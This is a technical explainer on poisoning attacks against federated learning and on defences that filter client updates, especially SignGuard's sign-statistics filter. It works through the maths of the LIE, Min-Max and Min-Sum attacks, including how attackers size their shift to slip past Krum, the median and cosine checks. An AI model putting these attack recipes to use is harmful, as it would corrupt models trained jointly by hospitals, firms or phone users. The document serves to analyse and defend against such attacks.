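# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning from gradient signs, without a clean reference dataset

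## Federated learning, malicious clients and the missing clean dataset

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. A central server holds the model. Each client trains it on its own records and sends back only a list of numbers describing a change to the model. The server then combines these lists. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), systems in use include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard phone keyboard, credit-risk prediction at WeBank, and MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

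The server cannot inspect the clients' data or watch them train, so a malicious client can send back anything. Some defences compare each client's update with one the server computes on its own clean data. Others use only the clients' updates, and one family of these checks whether each number in an update is positive or negative.

### One training round

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a vector w of adjustable numbers. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one coordinate per parameter, which gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves w a small step against the gradient, computed each time on a small random batch of examples.

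In a federated round, the server sends the current w to all clients or a random selection of them. Each client trains on its own data and returns a vector, the client update. The server applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns many vectors into one, to all the updates and uses the result to change w.

Schemes differ in what the client returns. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) analyses one in which each client computes a single gradient at w and sends it. In FedAvg, Google's standard method, a client may take several training steps to reach a local model wᵢ, then send the difference wᵢ − w. After one local step, this difference is the gradient times a negative constant, so all the signs flip and the server can flip them back. After several steps, it is a sum of gradients computed at different points along the client's path, and clients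 with different data can drift apart. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) notes that, for the aggregation rules it studies, it makes no difference whether clients send models or gradients. But this leaves open whether honest clients still resemble each other after twenty local steps, which a filter that looks for odd updates depends on.

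### What a malicious client can do

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send the server anything. The word comes from distributed computing, where it describes machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and the vectors the honest clients are proposing, and can collude. Few real attackers would know that much. Fang and colleagues therefore separate full knowledge from partial knowledge, where the attacker sees only the data and models on the clients it controls, and they use full knowledge to estimate an upper bound on the threat. Control of many clients is more plausible, since an attacker can register fake clients as well as compromise real ones.

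Attackers also have different goals. Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs until it is unusable. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that carry a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small logo in the corner of an image. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023) consider backdoors hard to mitigate because accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't change. For either goal, the attacker can corrupt the training data on its clients, for instance by swapping labels, or skip the training and write the harmful update directly, and the server receives a vector in both cases.

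How similar honest updates are depends on the clients' data. Clients have IID (independent and identically distributed) data when all their examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID data when the distributions differ. Sagar and colleagues say most real datasets are non-IID. To simulate this with images of handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues split 100 clients into ten groups, one per digit. An image of a 5 goes to the fifth group with probability 0.5 and to each other group with probability about 0.056. Clients in different groups then send different updates even when they are all honest, so a server that looks for outliers will find honest clients among them.

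### Combining updates by comparing them with each other

The simplest aggregation rule is the mean, and a single Byzantine client can control it completely. To make the average of n clients' updates equal some vector U, the attacker sends nU minus the sum of the other clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works against every weighted sum that gives each client a non-zero weight.

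Several rules try to limit this damage:

- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value among the clients.
- The trimmed mean also goes parameter by parameter. It discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, where k should be at least the number of malicious clients.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one client's update. With at most f malicious clients, each update gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the lowest score wins. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.
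- Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then averages, for each parameter, the values closest to the median of that set. It exists because one abnormal parameter can distort the distances on which Krum relies.

All of them need to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum, would prevent.

They also need an honest majority. Suppose five clients each send a value for a single parameter. If three honest clients send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and two malicious ones send 100, the median is 0.3, the highest honest value. If three of the five are malicious, they can set the median to any value. No other formula avoids this problem. If half the updates cluster around one vector and half around another, the server would have to produce the same output whichever half is honest, and the attacker can move its half as far away as it wants.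 Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most 48 malicious clients in 100. Bulyan's requires f ≤ (n − 3)/4, which allows at most 24.

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's robustness coefficient as the worst case, over all inputs, of the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the variance of the honest updates. With n clients, f of them malicious, the coefficient can be finite only if n > 2f, and no rule can bring it below f/(n − 2f). This lower bound is 1/3 with 20 malicious clients in 100, 2 with 40, and 24.5 with 49. Because the coefficient is relative to the honest variance, non-IID data, which increase that variance, let the attacker cause a larger error even when its share of the clients stays the same.

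A finite coefficient can still allow large errors. Fang and colleagues had malicious clients search in each round for the updates that would push the aggregate furthest against the direction it would otherwise take. With Krum as the aggregation rule, this raised the error rate of a neural network for handwritten digits from 0.11 to 0.75. The theorems still held because they bound the error only up to constants, which were large enough to allow this increase. These rules can also raise the error rate when nobody attacks. Cao and colleagues distributed CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, across clients in a non-IID way. The model had an error rate of 0.16 with the mean, 0.24 with the trimmed mean and 0.54 with Krum.

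### Checking updates against clean data

Cao and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of any root of trust, since every client could be malicious from the server's perspective. To address this, they propose FLTrust, which gives the server a small dataset known to be clean. Such data are called root data or validation data, among other names, and "auxiliary data" is the general term.

In each round the FLTrust server trains on its auxiliary data as if it were a client and obtains an update g₀. It then computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each client update gᵢ,

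cos(gᵢ, g₀) = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Negative values become zero, and the result is the client's trust score. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀, so that nobody gains influence by shouting, and takes the average weighted by trust scores. A hundred auxiliary examples were enough in the authors' default tests. Against attacks that they had optimised for FLTrust, the error rate stayed close to that of unattacked FedAvg with 40 to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. The clients still earn their keep: on non-IID digits, a model trained on the server's hundred examples alone had an error rate of 0.21, against 0.05 for FLTrust.

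One can also ask directly whether an update helps. In Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed for clients that send gradients, the server draws a few examples after the updates have arrived, so that attackers cannot tailor their vectors to them. It scores an update u as

loss(w) − loss(w − γu) − ρ‖u‖²,

where γ is the learning rate and ρ a small constant. The first two terms estimate how much the update would lower the loss, and the last penalises length, on the reasoning that a short vector does little harm even if it is wrong. The server drops the b lowest scores and averages the remainder. In principle one honest client is enough, as long as b is at least the number of faulty ones. The majority requirement disappears because the server now has evidence from outside the clients.

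Fang and colleagues tried a similar test on top of the older rules. For every client, the server computes the global model with and without that client's contribution and compares the two on 100 validation examples. It then removes the clients whose inclusion raises the error rate the most (error-rate-based rejection) or the loss the most (loss-function-based rejection). With 20 of 100 clients malicious, the results were mixed. Under an attack designed for the trimmed mean, loss-based rejection lowered the trimmed mean's error rate from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as with no attack. Under an attack designed for Krum, it lowered Krum's error rate only from 0.72 to 0.58. Error-based rejection made the median worse under the trimmed-mean attack, raising its error rate from 0.19 to 0.25. Fang and colleagues explain such cases by saying that the test sometimes removes honest clients. A clean dataset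 therefore doesn't guarantee a good defense, and how the server uses it matters a good deal.

### Why the server may not have clean data

Cao and colleagues argue that a hundred clean examples are cheap to collect. Google had its employees type on Gboard to build such a set, and anyone can pay people to label digits. The argument seems right about the cost for those tasks, but it does not extend to every task. The coordinator of a group of hospitals would need its own patient records and doctors to label them, but the hospitals chose federated learning to avoid handing records over. Collecting examples from the internet is easier, but an attacker may have poisoned them, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail with poisoned auxiliary data.

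The harder problem is that the data must resemble what the clients hold, and the server cannot look at what the clients hold. FLTrust's convergence proof covers any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the auxiliary data and every client's data come from the same distribution. Cao and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by drawing a growing share of the auxiliary examples from a single class. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, where an unbiased sample takes 10% from each class:

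| Share of auxiliary data from one class | No attack | Attack optimised for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With ten classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 0.90, so at 80% bias the defence destroys the model even without an attack. This is presumably because g₀ points towards classifying one class correctly, so honest clients with other data receive little or no trust. Moderate bias does no visible harm until there is an attack, so a server that tested its set-up without one would not detect a problem at 40%.

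Zeno has a similar weakness. Its guarantee holds only if the server's examples give an unbiased estimate of the overall loss. When clients have different data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server holds the entire training set, which federated learning rules out by design. The assumption would hold, for example, when a coordinator hands out portions of its own data to volunteers' computers.

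### Doing without: a clean start, or signs

A server without clean data needs some other reference. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, December 2025) takes one from the first training rounds, on the assumption that no client is malicious during them. The server computes cosine similarities between the clients' gradients for the model's last layer, splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as normal. From that cluster it estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarity scores. In later rounds it rejects any client whose score lies too many σ from μ.

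The GShield tests used 50 clients, 5 to 25% of them malicious, and covered only label flipping, where malicious clients relabel one class as another. With a quarter of the clients malicious and five clean rounds, the model still correctly classified 92% of the attacked class on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, against 89% for the best competing defence. On one of two network-traffic datasets, the figures were 77% and less than 1%. All the attacks began after the clean rounds, so the tests do not cover an attacker present from the start, who would help to define what counts as normal.

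Sign-based defences need neither a clean dataset nor, in their basic form, a clean period. The element-wise sign of a vector replaces each positive coordinate with +1, each negative one with −1, and leaves zeros as they are. Take an update with eight coordinates:

g = (0.30, −0.12, 0.05, 0, −0.40, 0.21, −0.03, 0.08)

sign(g) = (+1, −1, +1, 0, −1, +1, −1, +1)

An update's sign statistics are the shares of its coordinates that are positive, zero and negative. If an update has eight coordinates, of which four are positive, one is zero and three are negative, the shares are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. A real model's update may have millions of coordinates, but the summary is still three numbers per client, and the server can compute them from the update alone. SignGuard, which Xu and others proposed in 2021, sorts clients partly by these shares.

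The three shares omit much of the information in an update. If a client multiplies g by 100, the shares stay the same, so a sign-based filter needs a separate check on length. Shuffling the coordinates also leaves the shares unchanged, although the update now points in a different direction. Sending −g swaps the positive and negative shares, which is visible here because they differ (0.375 and 0.5) but would be invisible if they were equal. The server also still needs an honest majority, because it compares clients only with each other. Signs are useful in a narrower set of cases, such as the LIE attack, where colluding clients all make the same small shift, too small for a distance-based rule to detect but large enough to turn many small positive coordinates negative.

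## Why a small coordinated shift changes the signs

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker can do damage without changing any parameter by a lot. Their LIE attack keeps every change within the normal variation among honest clients' updates. Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan miss it because they all assume that a damaging attack must change at least some parameters by a lot. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering*, analysed why defences miss the attack and found that it detectably changes the gradient signs. They based their defence, SignGuard, on that analysis.

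### The attack and its largest step

For each coordinate j, let μⱼ be the mean of the honest clients' updates and σⱼ their standard deviation. Every malicious client sends the same vector,

(g_m)ⱼ = μⱼ − z σⱼ,

with one positive number z for all coordinates. Baruch and colleagues add zσⱼ where Xu and colleagues subtract it, but their clients send whole models, which move against the gradient, so for a single local step the two versions amount to the same attack.

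The attacker wants z as large as possible while the malicious value can still pass for the median. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs 16 honest clients whose values lie even lower than its own. Sorted from the bottom, the list then starts with 16 honest values, and the ten identical malicious ones fill positions 17 to 26. The median of 50 values is the average of positions 25 and 26, so it equals the malicious value. If 16 of the 40 honest clients lie below, 24 lie above. For normally distributed values, the share above μⱼ − zσⱼ is φ(z), the cumulative standard normal function. With n clients, f of them malicious, the rule is therefore to take the largest z for which

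φ(z) < (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋) / (n − f).

Here the bound is 24/40 = 0.6, so z ≈ 0.25. With 20 malicious clients it would be 0.8, so z ≈ 0.84. The rule is based on averages, so in any one coordinate more or fewer than 16 honest clients may lie below the malicious value. Under the normal model, the median equals the malicious value in a little over half the coordinates.

The preprint of February 2019 computes the bound differently, dividing by all n clients, which gives 34/50 and z ≈ 0.47 in this example. The right denominator is n − f, because only honest clients can have values beyond the malicious one, as one NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) suggested. *SoK* (2025), a later benchmark of attacks and defences, gives the corrected bound and notes that the attack assumes IID, normally distributed parameters. Experimenters often pick z by hand. Xu and colleagues use 0.3, slightly above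 the bound for their 50 clients, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses 1.5.

### Why distance tests miss it

Write S for the sum of σⱼ² over all coordinates. By the definition of the standard deviation, S is also the average squared distance of an honest update from the honest mean μ. The malicious vector differs from μ by zσⱼ in each coordinate, so

‖g_m − μ‖² = z² S.

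At z = 0.3, the attacker's squared distance from the mean is 9% of the honest average, S. At least one honest client must be at or above that average, so for any z below 1 some honest client is farther from the mean than the attacker. In practice, nearly all of them may be. When a vector has millions of coordinates with mostly independent noise, the squared distances of honest updates are all close to S, and almost only the malicious vectors lie near the mean.

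Xu and colleagues make the same claim in the first half of their Proposition 1, for IID data with bounded gradient variance and small enough z. In their proof, they derive upper bounds on the expected squared distances of the malicious vector and an honest one, and note that the malicious vector's bound is smaller by a factor of z². This does not show that its distance is smaller, since the honest distance could be far below its own bound. The identity above avoids this problem because both sides are exact.

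Krum measures distances between clients instead of distances from the mean, which helps the attacker even more. The squared distance between two honest updates averages about 2S, because both carry noise, while the squared distance between an honest update and the malicious vector averages only (1 + z²)S. With 50 clients and 10 attackers, Krum adds up each client's squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours and picks the client with the lowest total. A malicious vector has nine identical copies at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours at about 1.09S, so its score is about 32S. An honest client has ten malicious neighbours at about 1.09S and 28 honest ones at about 2.05S, so its score is about 68S. If actual distances lie near these averages, Krum picks the attacker. Baruch and colleagues found that it did so even at z = 1.5 with 12 of 51 clients malicious. At that z the malicious vector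 is farther from the mean than the typical honest update, so Krum presumably picked it because of its identical copies.

### Why cosine similarity misses it too

A server might compare directions instead of distances. The cosine between the malicious vector and the honest mean is

cos(g_m, μ) = (‖μ‖² − z⟨σ, μ⟩) / (‖μ‖ ‖g_m‖),

where σ is the vector of standard deviations. Suppose ⟨σ, μ⟩ is close to zero, which happens when the positive and negative coordinates of the mean roughly balance. The shift is then perpendicular to the mean, and the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + z²R), with R = S/‖μ‖². If honest updates all have about the same length, their average cosine with μ is 1/√(1 + R). For z below 1 the malicious vector is therefore better aligned with the honest mean than the average honest client is. With R = 25 and z = 0.3, the figures are 0.55 for the attacker and 0.20 for an honest client.

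The balance condition matters. If most of the mean's coordinates are positive, the shift points partly against the mean, and the attacker's cosine drops.

Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different proof. They need an honest client whose update is farther from the mean than the malicious vector is, but shorter than the malicious vector and at least as long as the mean. This is awkward to combine with their first claim. A typical honest update has squared length ‖μ‖² + S, and under the balance condition the malicious one has ‖μ‖² + z²S, so the malicious vector is longer than a typical honest update only when z exceeds 1. Their proof needs z to be small enough to keep the malicious vector close to the mean and large enough to make it longer than the honest update, which is possible only if some honest client has an unusually short update. The conclusion still holds, because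 the direct calculation does not need a long malicious vector.

### What happens to the signs

Subtracting zσⱼ makes a positive coordinate negative as soon as zσⱼ exceeds μⱼ. If the server uses the coordinate-wise median and the malicious value becomes the median, the aggregate has the wrong sign wherever

0 < μⱼ/σⱼ < z.

Negative coordinates only become more negative, so their signs don't change. Under the plain mean, the honest clients dilute the shift. With a share β of malicious clients, the aggregate is μⱼ − zβσⱼ, so a positive coordinate changes sign only when z > μⱼ/(βσⱼ). If 20% of clients are malicious, z must exceed 5μⱼ/σⱼ. This is why the undefended average withstood LIE better than Krum, the trimmed mean or Bulyan in Baruch and colleagues' tests, although a cruder attack breaks it.

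The number of signs that change depends on how large μⱼ/σⱼ usually is. For illustration, suppose that this ratio follows a normal distribution across coordinates, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and that z is 0.3. Each coordinate of an honest update is the mean plus noise, and both are symmetric around zero, so about 50% of the coordinates are positive. A malicious coordinate is positive only where the ratio exceeds 0.3, or 1.5 of its standard deviations, which happens in about 7% of coordinates. The malicious update therefore has a very different sign pattern from an honest one, even though it is closer to the mean than almost any honest update and better aligned with it.

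The signs change because the attacker sends the mean without the noise. Averaging over clients leaves coordinates very close to zero compared with the spread between clients, so a small shift in one direction moves most of them across zero. If a malicious client instead subtracted 0.3σⱼ from its own noisy update, 38% of the coordinates would still be positive.

The table shows the same calculation for other spreads of the ratio, with z = 0.3 and 20% of clients malicious. The last two columns give the share of all coordinates where the aggregate has the wrong sign. For the median column, we assume that the median equals the malicious value.

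| Standard deviation of μⱼ/σⱼ | Malicious vector, positive share | Wrong signs, median | Wrong signs, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 50% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 23% | 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 12% | 2% |

When clients agree strongly, the ratios of mean gradient to noise are large and the attack is hard to detect, but it also changes few signs. The mean gradient can be much larger than the noise early in training, but the noise dominates later, so the attack should become more damaging and easier to detect as training goes on.

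As evidence that the ratio is small in real networks, Xu and colleagues say that the LIE paper measured standard deviations larger than the means. The preprint contains no such measurement, but the abstract of the published version of *A Little Is Enough* does say that the variance between workers' gradients is high enough for the attack even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Xu and colleagues also tested their prediction directly by training a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10, both without an attack. In each round they computed the clients' average sign shares and those of a hypothetical LIE vector. They report that the results support the prediction. This is good evidence for two networks under their default settings, with IID data and one local step per round, but it doesn't show how the shares would develop once an attack had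 started to change the model.

The 7% figure also assumes that the attacker knows the honest mean exactly, as Xu and colleagues assume in their threat model. LIE is attractive partly because the attacker can instead estimate μⱼ and σⱼ from the clients it controls. With ten such clients, the estimated mean has an error of about 0.32σⱼ in each coordinate, which is as large as the shift. This error restores some noise, raising the positive share in the example from 7% to about 21%. That makes the attack a little harder to detect, but the share is still far from 50%.

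The number of zeros can also help reveal the attack. If a coordinate is zero for some honest clients but not others, its mean is usually nonzero, so the malicious vector has fewer zeros than a typical honest update. If every honest client sends zero for a coordinate, σⱼ is also zero and the attack does not change that coordinate.

### How steady the shares are

Detection requires honest clients to have similar shares of positive coordinates. For d independent coordinates, each positive with probability p, the standard error of the positive share is √(p(1 − p)/d). With a million coordinates and p = 0.5, this is 0.05 percentage points, and the gap between 50% and 7% is more than 800 times as large. A consistent shift across the coordinates is therefore easy to detect, even though a single coordinate gives almost no evidence about whether a client is honest. Even a small random sample of the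 coordinates would be enough.

However, coordinates are not independent. In backpropagation, the gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by the error signal of the neuron it feeds. Many networks use activations that are never negative, so for a single training example, all the non-zero gradients of weights into one neuron have the same sign. Averaging over a batch weakens this pattern but doesn't remove it. If the signs of two coordinates have an average correlation ρ, the standard error cannot fall below √(ρ p(1 − p)), however many coordinates there are. A correlation of 0.01 gives a minimum standard error of 5 percentage points. The 43-point gap would still be obvious, but the 12-point gap in the last row of the table would be much less clear.

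A separate problem is that the calculation treats honest updates as draws from one distribution. With non-IID data, a client that holds mostly one class has its own mean gradient and may have its own typical share of positive signs. Counting more coordinates only measures that difference more precisely. Another NeurIPS reviewer saw variance among honest workers as the real weakness behind LIE and wanted the paper to discuss it more. Variance from batch noise helps a sign-based filter by keeping honest shares near a common value, but variance from different data spreads those shares apart.

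The analysis also covers only shifts in the same direction in every coordinate. In the backdoor version of LIE, the attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger and then forces each parameter into the range μⱼ ± zσⱼ, with z = 0.2 in Baruch and colleagues' tests. Parameters move up or down as the backdoor requires, so the argument does not imply that the share of positive signs must change.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

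LIE fixes the size of its step in advance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), find the largest step that keeps the malicious vector among the honest ones. The attacker fixes a direction p, sends

g_m = μ + γp

from every malicious client, and searches for the largest γ that satisfies a constraint. There are two versions:

- Min-Max requires the greatest distance from g_m to any honest update to be no larger than the greatest distance between two honest updates.
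- Min-Sum requires the sum of squared distances from g_m to all honest updates to be no larger than the largest such sum for any honest update.

Neither attack requires knowledge of the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr try three directions: the negative standard deviation (−σ), the inverse unit vector (−μ/‖μ‖), and the inverse sign (−sign(μ)).

Xu and colleagues state in one sentence that their analysis of LIE also holds for Min-Max and Min-Sum. Some algebra helps test this. With h honest clients, the sum of squared distances from any vector v to their updates is h(‖v − μ‖² + S), where μ is the mean of those updates and S is their mean squared distance from it. Min-Sum therefore only requires the malicious update g_m to be no farther from the mean than the farthest honest update. Min-Max has no equally simple formula, but if honest updates deviate from the mean by similar amounts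 in nearly perpendicular directions, it also allows a distance of about √S. When the deviations are less regular, Min-Max can allow more, and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe its search region as the larger of the two.

In the direction −σ, both attacks are LIE with z of about 1 or more. The distance half of Proposition 1 no longer applies, because the malicious vector is at least as far from the mean as a typical honest client's. It is still not an outlier, and its cosine is also ordinary when the mean is balanced. However, its signs are much stronger evidence of an attack than before. In the illustrative example, a coordinate would stay positive only if its ratio exceeded 1, which is five standard deviations from zero, so practically every coordinate is negative. Xu and colleagues' conclusion about signs therefore holds for this direction, and more strongly than for LIE.

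The shares of positive and negative signs do not reveal an attack that uses the inverse unit vector when the mean's signs are balanced. In this attack, g_m is a multiple of the mean, and *FedReview* (2024) describes Min-Max and Min-Sum as scaling attacks in most cases. With R = 25 and γ ≈ √S, the malicious vector is −4μ, so every sign is reversed but the shares stay the same. If 20% of clients are attackers, the plain average becomes 0.8μ − 0.8μ = 0 and training stops. The inverse sign gives nearly the same result, because each coordinate moves past zero and the positive share stays at 50%.

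Proposition 1's claim about cosine similarity is also wrong for these directions. In the example, the cosine with the honest mean is −1 for the inverse unit vector and about −0.7 for the inverse sign, so comparing directions would expose them if the server had a trustworthy reference. Sign shares can still help if the mean has unequal numbers of positive and negative coordinates. If 55% of its coordinates are positive, the reversed vector has 45%, while noise keeps individual honest clients at about 51%. But this six-point gap does not come from the mechanism that exposes LIE, and correlated coordinates or differences between clients could easily hide it.

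How much this gap in the analysis matters depends on which direction attackers would use. *FedReview* found Min-Max ineffective in what it calls practical federated learning, even with no defence, because the scaling factor was too small. That fits the formula, because when the spread between clients is no larger than the mean, γ is only enough to cancel the mean, and the attacker sends an update close to zero. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, where clients sent single gradients, the best direction varied. The negative standard deviation did the most damage on CIFAR-10 against every rule except Krum, but the inverse sign worked best on MNIST and the inverse unit vector on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. They suggest that an attacker test the directions on a small simulated federation and choose the most damaging one. Later papers also differ in the direction they use. *FedGraM*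 (2025), for instance, defines both attacks with the inverse unit vector. Xu and colleagues tested SignGuard only with the negative standard deviation, which is the only one of the three directions for which their argument about signs holds.

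## How SignGuard filters updates

SignGuard, by Xu and colleagues, filters updates by their sign statistics. It also checks each update's length separately, because the shares of each sign don't reflect length. The server averages only the updates that pass both checks.

### The algorithm

In each round the server receives n gradients g₁, …, gₙ and does the following:

1. Compute the length ‖gᵢ‖ of every gradient and the median M of all n lengths.
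2. Put client i in the set S₁ if 0.1 ≤ ‖gᵢ‖/M ≤ 3.
3. Draw 10% of the coordinates at random, the same ones for every client, and compute each client's shares of positive, zero and negative signs among them. Every client is now a point with three coordinates between 0 and 1.
4. Group the n points with a clustering algorithm, Mean-Shift, and let S₂ be the largest cluster.
5. Take the clients in both sets, S = S₁ ∩ S₂. This is the trusted set.
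6. Shorten every trusted gradient that is longer than M to length M, and average:

g̃ = (1/|S|) Σ gᵢ · min(1, M/‖gᵢ‖), summed over the clients i in S.

The server then moves the model a step against g̃. Both filters start from all n clients, so an update that is too long for S₁ still counts toward the size of its cluster. The procedure takes little compute because the server reads each gradient only a few times and clusters n short vectors, whereas Krum compares every pair of full gradients.

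The upper length limit removes updates that would dominate the average. The server measures length against the median because a few enormous updates could make the mean arbitrarily large. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), which proposes another defence that clips to a median length, argues that a malicious minority cannot control the median even if it knows all the updates. The minority can still move it a little. If 10 of 50 clients are malicious and all send very long updates, the median rises to about the 63rd percentile of the honest lengths. If they all send very short ones, it falls to about the 38th. These shifts have little effect when the honest lengths are similar.

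The lower limit keeps updates close to zero from diluting the average. Such updates can't push the model in a bad direction, but ten of them among 50 would shrink the step by a fifth.

Clipping limits the influence of long updates that pass the length filter. Without it, a malicious update of length 3M would have three times the influence of a typical honest one. With it, b malicious clients in a trusted set of m can add a vector of length at most bM/m to the average. This bound gives limited protection because honest updates are mostly noise that cancels when the server averages them. In the earlier example with R = 25, honest updates are about 5.1 times as long as the honest mean μ. If 10 of 50 clients send −5.1μ, their updates pass the length filter and clipping leaves them unchanged, but the average becomes −0.22μ, which reverses the direction of training. The other filter therefore has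 to remove most malicious updates of ordinary length.

Drawing coordinates at random reduces computation and makes the sign count hard to manipulate. If the server always used the same coordinates, an attacker could balance its signs on those and alter the rest freely. Sampling loses little accuracy. With a million parameters and independent signs, it raises the standard error from 0.05 to about 0.16 percentage points.

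### Why Mean-Shift

Mean-Shift groups points by density. Starting at a client's point, the algorithm averages all points within a fixed radius, called the bandwidth, and moves to that average. It repeats this until it stops moving. Points whose paths end in the same place form one cluster, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. On 10,000 artificial points scattered around three centres, scikit-learn's *A demo of the mean-shift clustering algorithm* finds three clusters using only a bandwidth estimated from the data.

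K-Means, the more familiar alternative to Mean-Shift, takes the number of clusters as an input and minimises the total squared distance between points and their cluster's centre. Two clusters are enough if all malicious clients send the same vector, but may not be if they send different ones. Suppose 40 honest clients have a positive share of 0.5, five malicious clients have 0.3, and another five have 0 because they send only negative values. K-Means with two clusters can group the 0.3 clients either with the honest ones, at a total squared distance of 0.18 on the positive share, or with the other attackers, at 0.23. It chooses the first grouping, so the 0.3 clients end up in the trusted set. Mean-Shift with a bandwidth of 0.1 finds three clusters and keeps only the 40 honest clients.

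Two-cluster K-Means also splits the clients when nobody is attacking. If 50 honest clients have shares scattered evenly around 0.5, it splits them near the middle, and the server discards almost half of them.

Mean-Shift avoids both problems only with a suitable bandwidth, which Xu and colleagues do not give. A bandwidth that is too large puts malicious clients in the honest cluster. One that is too small splits the honest clients into fragments, and a group of identical malicious updates, which always stays together, may then become the largest cluster.

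By default, scikit-learn's *mean shift* sets the bandwidth with a heuristic based on the median of all pairwise distances, including those to the attackers' points. Pairs of honest clients make up about (1 − β)² of all pairs, where β is the malicious share of clients. Above β ≈ 0.29 that is less than half, so if malicious clients choose sign shares far from the honest ones and from each other, the median distance can become as large as the gap the filter is supposed to find. The bandwidth also shrinks when the points are close together, so the filter may split honest clients over differences far too small to matter. An implementer could instead fix the bandwidth after measuring how much the sign shares vary in training without an attack, but this requires knowing that the training was clean.

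### One round with seven clients

Clients A to E in this invented example are honest. F takes an honest gradient, reverses its signs and multiplies it by ten. G sends a gradient of ordinary length with mostly negative signs. The last column gives the value each client sends for one parameter.

| Client | Length | Positive | Zero | Negative | Value for one parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
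| B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| D | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| E | 1.40 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| F | 12.00 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.47 | −0.90 |
| G | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | −0.05 |

The median length is 1.10, so the length filter accepts anything from 0.11 to 3.30. It rejects F and keeps the other six, including G.

With a bandwidth of 0.1, the sign filter's Mean-Shift step groups A to F in one cluster and leaves G alone in another, because the points for A to F all lie within about 0.05 of each other and G is more than 0.4 away from any of them. The larger cluster includes F, whose signs look normal.

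Only A to E are in both sets. The server leaves A, B and C as they are, multiplies D by 1.10/1.20 and E by 1.10/1.40, and averages the five updates. For the parameter in the last column, D and E are both 0.055 after clipping, so the average is (0.02 − 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.055 + 0.055)/5 = 0.030. A plain mean of all seven clients would be −0.111, which has the wrong sign.

F was filtered out because it multiplied its reversed gradient by ten. If it had sent the reversed gradient at its original length of 1.20, the median length would still be 1.10 and F would pass both filters. The result for the same parameter would then fall from 0.030 to 0.011.

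### SignGuard-Sim and SignGuard-Dist

Two variants address this gap by adding a fourth feature to the three sign shares that Mean-Shift uses. SignGuard-Sim adds the cosine similarity between a client's gradient and a reference, and SignGuard-Dist adds the Euclidean distance between them. Everything else stays the same.

Xu and colleagues offer two alternatives to a reference computed from clean data. The server can compare each gradient with all the others and use the median similarity or distance, which needs no reference vector. It can also compare each gradient with the previous round's aggregate.

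The table shows the results of both in the earlier example, which has 50 clients (ten of them malicious), honest noise of 25 times the squared length of μ, and a mean with balanced signs. The figures for the previous aggregate assume that it averaged 40 honest gradients and that μ has not changed since. Distances are in multiples of the length of μ.

| Client | Median cosine with other clients | Cosine with previous aggregate | Median distance to other clients |
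|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.04 | 0.15 | 7.1 |
| Malicious, LIE with z = 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| Malicious, −5.1μ | −0.20 | −0.78 | 7.9 |

Sign shares cannot reveal the reversed gradient here, but its cosine is clearly different under either method. The LIE vector still scores better than an honest gradient on every measure. Clustering can nevertheless exclude it, because a client that agrees unusually well with the others can fall outside the main cluster, just as one that disagrees can, if the bandwidth is small enough to separate them.

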